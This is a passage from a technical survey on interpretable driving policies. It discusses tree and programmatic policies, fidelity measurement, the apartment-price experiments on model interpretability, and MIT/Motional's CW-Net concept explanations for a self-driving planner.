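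A readable policy can also be a program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive in the racing simulator TORCS, then searched a small purpose-built language for a program that behaved much like the network. They report that such programs can drive more smoothly than the networks and transfer more easily to new environments. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes programs that people can edit and claims that they match the original networks. Each condition in these programs can combine several inputs, which shortens the program but makes each line harder to read.

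A decision tree fitted to a network's decisions can either replace the network as the driving policy or be used only to explain it. If the tree drives, its rules are the policy, and the designer only has to test how well it drives. If the network still drives, the tree explains only the decisions on which the two agree, so anyone who offers such a tree should report its fidelity, which is the share of those decisions.

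Even a high fidelity score can mislead because emergencies are rare. If one decision in 200 is an emergency, a tree could disagree with the network in every emergency and still score 99.5%. Fidelity therefore needs to be measured separately in near-collisions, on scenes that the network itself reaches when driving.

A tree can also agree with the network and still explain its decisions wrongly. For example, a tree fitted to middle-lane drives by the earlier edge-following policy could agree with the network almost perfectly while testing the lane force instead of the edge.

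In their survey, Atakishiyev and colleagues list translating a network into a more readable model as one type of explanation for end-to-end driving, but they cite no study of it.

### How large a tree can be

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) notes that VIPER learns trees with 1,000 nodes, which are better suited to automatic verification than to reading. An engineer can still use a tree of that size to explain a particular lane change, but can no longer see at a glance that a check is missing.

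SYMPOL, the method developed by Marton and colleagues, trains sharp trees directly with PPO and produces trees of about 50 nodes on average. In one experiment, reading a small tree exposed a shortcut the agent had learned. The agent had to avoid lava in a grid world and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but its tree contained no test for the goal. It had learned to follow the wall instead. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree did test for the goal. A driving agent trained on only one road could learn a similar shortcut that its rewards would not reveal.

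### Whether readability costs performance

Atakishiyev and colleagues say that the automotive community generally sees a trade-off between safety and explainability, with end-to-end networks on one side and modular systems on the other. Rudin's evidence against such a trade-off came mostly from prediction, so the driving results are a useful addition to it.

These results suggest that using a readable policy often lowers performance only slightly. In lane keeping, an ICCT with two inputs per leaf formula scored 4% lower than the largest network, and one with all inputs scored almost as high as the network. In the figure-eight, a 46-parameter tree that imitated the largest network had the highest average score, though its lead over that network was within the margin of error.

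Marton and colleagues report less encouraging results. In a lunar-lander task where 200 counts as success, their network scored 241, SYMPOL scored −57, and trees fitted to the network scored −150 and −197. These results probably differ from Paleja and colleagues' partly because SYMPOL's leaves hold constant actions, whereas the linear formulas in an ICCT can adjust the action within each leaf. The two groups also used different training algorithms, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Marton and colleagues consider trees better suited to tasks with distinct categories than to physical relationships, which are a large part of driving.

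Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, fitting about 40,000 linear rules, trees and small networks to trained agents. They rewrote the policies as plain sequences of operations and used running time and length to estimate how hard each would be for a person to follow. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of reward and simplicity in the lunar lander, and a tree did in the video game Pong. A compact network could also be shorter than a tree when written out.

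They found that the number of inputs predicted the simplicity of good policies better than any other property of the task. Fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. A readable policy should therefore be easier to find for an agent with only five forces as inputs, provided the forces contain the information the task requires.

Work on tree policies has continued, although much of it concerns games and control tasks rather than traffic. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts the ICCT to handle discrete as well as continuous actions, and trains it on named features that another module extracts. In the thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), Marton presents direct training as a way to get compact trees without the loss from converting a network.

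*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fits a tree to a pole-balancing policy and gives it a hand-made input called "Pole_Urgency", the closest parallel to driving forces. A tree that tests one input at a time needs many tests just to approximate a diagonal boundary, but the hand-made input lets it represent such a boundary directly. A driving tree has the same difficulty with a rule such as "brake when the push outweighs the speed force". If the designer supplies the difference between the two as a sixth input, one test is enough, but the reader then has to know how that input is calculated.

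## Whether explanations help people predict a car and notice its errors

A readable rule helps a passenger or a safety driver only if it changes what that person expects or does. Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people to work out a policy's output by hand, which nobody does in moving traffic. A person in the car needs to know what it will do next and whether that would be a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that nobody can manipulate or measure interpretability directly. A designer can change the number of inputs or show people the rule, and then measure how well they predict the model, follow it or correct it. On this view, whether a model is interpretable depends on how people behave when they use it, not on the designer's intuition.

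### Predicting, catching errors and trusting

To measure prediction, an experimenter shows people a scene, asks what the model will do, and compares their guess with what it does. If m is the model's output and u_m is the person's guess, the simulation error is

$$|m-u_m|$$

In the running highway scene, the invented decision tree brakes at 0.54 m/s². Someone who expects braking of 0.20 m/s² has a simulation error of 0.34 m/s². The error doesn't depend on how people arrive at their guess, so a passenger who has watched the car for a month may do as well as one who has read its rule.

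Yes-or-no questions are easier to ask but can mislead. If the car stays in its lane in 95 of 100 scenes, a person who always answers "no" to "Will it change lanes?" is right 95% of the time without understanding the car. Questions that everyone or nobody answers correctly don't help compare explanations either. The test therefore has to include scenes in which the car does something surprising.

A driver has to predict the traffic as well as the agent. Human-factors researchers call this wider skill situation awareness. Endsley's definition, as given in the National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998), is perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. A driver who reads a backward push of 0.0135 and knows that it comes from a car ahead has perceived the car and understood part of what it means. Projection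 also requires the closing speed, which none of the five forces contains.

Testing whether people notice errors requires scenes in which the model is wrong. When the output is a number, the score can be the distance between the model's wrong answer and the person's own answer, and a larger distance is usually better. In a car, the natural measure is whether the driver takes over. Suppose the car makes a dangerous choice in 10 of 100 scenes. One driver takes over in 8 of those 10 and in 5 of the other 90. Another takes over in all 100 and catches every error, but gets no benefit from the automation. An experimenter therefore has to count needless takeovers as well as missed errors, and record when each takeover happens. If the slower car is 5.6 m ahead and the closing speed is 6 m/s, a correct decision after one second is too late.

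Trust is the hardest of these to score, because more of it isn't always better. People should rely on a system where it does better than they would and overrule it where it does worse. Asking them how much they trust it gives their opinion, which may differ from what they do. One behavioural measure is the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where u₁ is a person's estimate before learning the model's answer m, and u₂ is the estimate afterwards. If someone values an apartment at $800,000, learns that the model's prediction is $1,200,000 and moves to $900,000, the weight is 100,000/400,000, or 0.25. A weight of 1 means that the person adopted the model's answer completely, which is sensible only if the model is the better judge.

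### An experiment with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used these measures in four experiments with 3,800 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Each apartment had eight features, including floor area, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance from the subway.

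The model was a linear rule that used either two features of an apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or all eight. Participants were given one version, and within each group some saw the rule's coefficients while others saw only its predictions. This made four conditions, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of the same apartments, and on typical apartments both versions made the same rounded predictions. Any difference in behaviour between the four conditions therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

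The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and estimated the price themselves. The first ten apartments were typical, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model handled these badly because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000.

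The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, in case New York's prices had confused people. The table gives the differences between conditions in standard errors, which measure how much a difference might vary by chance. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
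|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction: visible two-feature rule against the other three conditions | 12.1 lower | 10.4 lower |
| The same error: visible eight-feature rule against the other three | 8.0 higher | 7.2 higher |
| Distance from the model's prediction on typical apartments: visible two-feature rule against hidden eight-feature rule | No significant difference (0.7) | No significant difference (0.5) |
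| Error in estimating the true price of typical apartments: visible eight-feature rule against the other three | 2.7 higher | 4.8 higher |
| Distance from the model's wrong prediction for the three-bathroom apartment: visible rules against hidden rules | 3.0 lower | 4.2 lower |

People predicted the model best when they could see a two-feature rule. They did worst when they could see an eight-feature rule, worse even than when the rule was hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned the comparisons for the visible eight-feature rule in advance, which makes them weaker evidence, but the same pattern appeared in both experiments.

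Better prediction didn't lead people to use the model better. On typical apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have gained by following it more closely. But those with the short, visible rule followed the model no more closely than those with the long, hidden one. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so a smaller one may have gone undetected. In that experiment, participants with the short, visible rule reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

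Most surprisingly, people who could see the model's rule stayed closer to its wrong prediction for the apartment with three bathrooms than people who couldn't. Common sense suggests the opposite, since anyone who reads "$350,000 per bathroom" should be able to tell that the rule will overvalue a small apartment with three bathrooms.

The result for the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was less clear. People who saw the model's rule and people who didn't showed no significant difference in how far they moved from its prediction, but those who saw the rule estimated the actual price less accurately. Participants with no model did better than those who had one.

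Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the reason. In one, participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew that there would be a model. The weight of advice was about the same for the short, visible rule as for the long, hidden one, but people who saw the rule corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note that an apartment's configuration was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of a visible rule essentially disappeared. The researchers conclude that the coefficients probably gave people too much information to take in, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

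### How far this carries over to driving

A force-based agent with a neural-network policy most resembles the hidden two-feature model, because it has few inputs and a rule that people don't see. The invented decision tree over the five forces resembles the visible two-feature model. People predicted better when they could see a short rule, so the experiment supports short, readable policies more than readable inputs alone. A tree with 1,000 nodes would be closer to the visible eight-feature model, which people predicted worst.

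A driver has less time to read an explanation than an apartment buyer does. At 28 m/s, a driver who spends two seconds reading five forces travels 56 m, more than the gap to the slower car in the running scene. If coefficients on a still page distracted people from an odd apartment, a changing display could plausibly distract drivers more from the road. The price experiments didn't test this, though, and a safety driver with weeks of practice might read the display at a glance.

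Catching an error also depended on information that the model ignored. The participants could notice the missing bedrooms because the screen listed all eight features, whether or not the model used them. A passenger who reads only the forces has no such extra information. The push is 0.0135 whether the slower car is 5.6 m or 40 m ahead, so the passenger would have to look through the windscreen to know when the gap is alarmingly short.

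The warning note is harder to provide in a car, because someone has to know in advance which scenes are unusual. Software could flag combinations of forces that rarely occurred in training, but it would miss the close car for the same reason the passenger does. A flag based on the full list of vehicles would work better.

The evidence on mistakes also comes from only two apartments, which were always shown last and which the model priced too high. Driving errors vary much more, and people notice some of them, such as a car drifting towards a barrier, without any explanation. Designers therefore have a good reason to test whether an explanation makes errors harder to notice, but they can't predict the result for a car from these experiments.

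### Named concepts inside a trained planner

A team from MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, tested explanations on a real car and published the results in *Nature* in September 2026. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), adds named concepts to an already trained planner. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how CW-Net works.

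The original planner reduces camera and lidar data to a summary of the surroundings, decides what the car should do and outputs a trajectory. The summary consists of unlabeled numbers, like the latent codes of image-based agents. CW-Net is a classifier in the middle of this process that turns the summary into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then has to use those concepts to choose the trajectory. A screen shows the concepts while the car drives.

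Suppose the classifier gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a probability of 0.9 and "close to cyclist" a probability of 0.1, and the planner brakes. A safety driver can read from the screen that the planner is responding to a stopped vehicle. If the road ahead is empty, the driver knows something is wrong.

The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million scenes from self-driving cars, each with several labelled concepts. They also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts would not make the car drive worse. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), written by the Motional engineer who co-led the work, reports that driving performance differed by less than 1% in tests against leading algorithms.

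Although the difference is small, it affects which planner the explanations describe. If the car acts only on the concepts, the explanation applies to the planner with CW-Net added. It applies to the original planner only in scenes where the two make the same decision for the same reason. Two planners can perform equally well on average and still differ in a few rare scenes, so an engineer who wants to repair the original planner should check that it makes the same mistake without CW-Net.

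Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage takes only the concepts as input. They have a stronger basis than the language model's reassuring sentences about the SUMO agent, because that model never received the network's calculations. But a network estimates the concepts' values, so those values can carry information that their labels don't describe.

### The traffic cone and the cyclist

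In two cases from the tests, the concepts corrected a safety driver's beliefs. In the first, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. According to Tomov, the screen showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The team could then predict the fault and eventually fix it.

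Removing the cone was a counterfactual test that ruled out the driver's explanation. The concept supplied a better hypothesis. Without it, the team would have had to guess what else to change at the site, and they could have kept removing objects without finding the cause, because there was no vehicle to remove.

In the other case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had recognized the cyclist and decided to stop. The concepts on the screen did not support that assumption. According to MIT AeroAstro, the planner was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because a separate emergency-braking procedure intervened when it got too close.

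Tomov adds that the vehicle as a whole did detect the cyclist, but the planner did not base its decisions on that. The driver noticed this and became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis confirmed that the caution was justified. Because this good explanation lowered trust, a study that counted rising trust as success would have scored the case as a failure, even though the driver now knew that the car was relying only on its backup system to avoid a collision.

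The case also shows a limit of any explanation that covers only the planner. The emergency brake acted outside the planner, so no concept caused the stop. The useful clue was that a concept that should have mattered did not. To interpret such a clue, the driver has to know that the car has a backup system that the screen doesn't describe. The same would be true of a force-based agent with a separate safety check.

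Both cases come from an experimental planner, which Tomov describes as an earlier version with competitive performance but notable gaps. Those gaps make it a good planner to search for errors. With a planner that had fewer faults, a safety driver might watch the screen for weeks before seeing anything useful, and might stop watching.

### Studies with more people

A few cases with a safety driver can show that an explanation helped, but not how often it would help other people, so the team also ran online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT AeroAstro reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. "Significantly" here means that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. MIT does not say how large it was.

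These studies measured prediction, which helps drivers only if it comes early enough for them to act. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a secondary report, says the researchers have not yet shown that people gain this insight early enough to intervene reliably.

A person at a computer also has more time to read the concepts than a driver does. The Rundown AI notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that the researchers' project page warns against distracting displays. The page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The classifier also makes errors, so the screen can show "close to cyclist" when there is no cyclist on the road. The obvious next step after the apartment experiments is to test whether drivers who watch the concepts miss hazards that other drivers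 notice.

### Comparing concepts with forces

Forces and CW-Net's concepts both put a small set of named quantities between the scene and the action. A designer defines each force with a formula, so an engineer can recalculate it. CW-Net learns its concepts from labelled examples, so nobody can recalculate "close to cyclist" by hand, and its boundary depends on which scenes the labels covered. But most people understand the phrase immediately, while a push of 0.0135 means little to anyone who doesn't know the coefficients.

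The decision has to pass through the forces only if the policy has no other inputs and no memory, and Wang and colleagues' highway agent does not meet that condition. CW-Net's designers meant it to meet the same condition within a planner that originally had no named quantities. This is an advantage for companies with a trained planner, because they can add concepts without starting again from a few hand-made inputs. In both designs, the final stage can still combine the named quantities in a way that a person can't follow.

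CW-Net's designers tested it on people. Wang and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues tested field-based agents by measuring how well the agents drove, learned or played. We can't tell from those results whether people predict an agent any better when they see the forces than when they only watch the road.

A test could follow the design of the apartment experiments. All participants would watch the same recorded drives. One group would see only the road, another would also see the five forces, and a third would see the road, the forces and the rule that uses them. The experimenter would ask participants to predict the agent's next action before showing it, and then ask whether they would have taken over.

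The two invented steering policies would make a hard test. After many drives in the middle lane, participants who see only the forces will probably believe that the car follows the lane force, because it appears to. The experimenter then shows the car at the centre of the left lane. Anyone who believes this will expect the car to go straight, but the edge-following policy steers right by 2.2, which gives a simulation error of 2.2. A participant who can see the rule only needs to notice that the weight on the lane force is zero.
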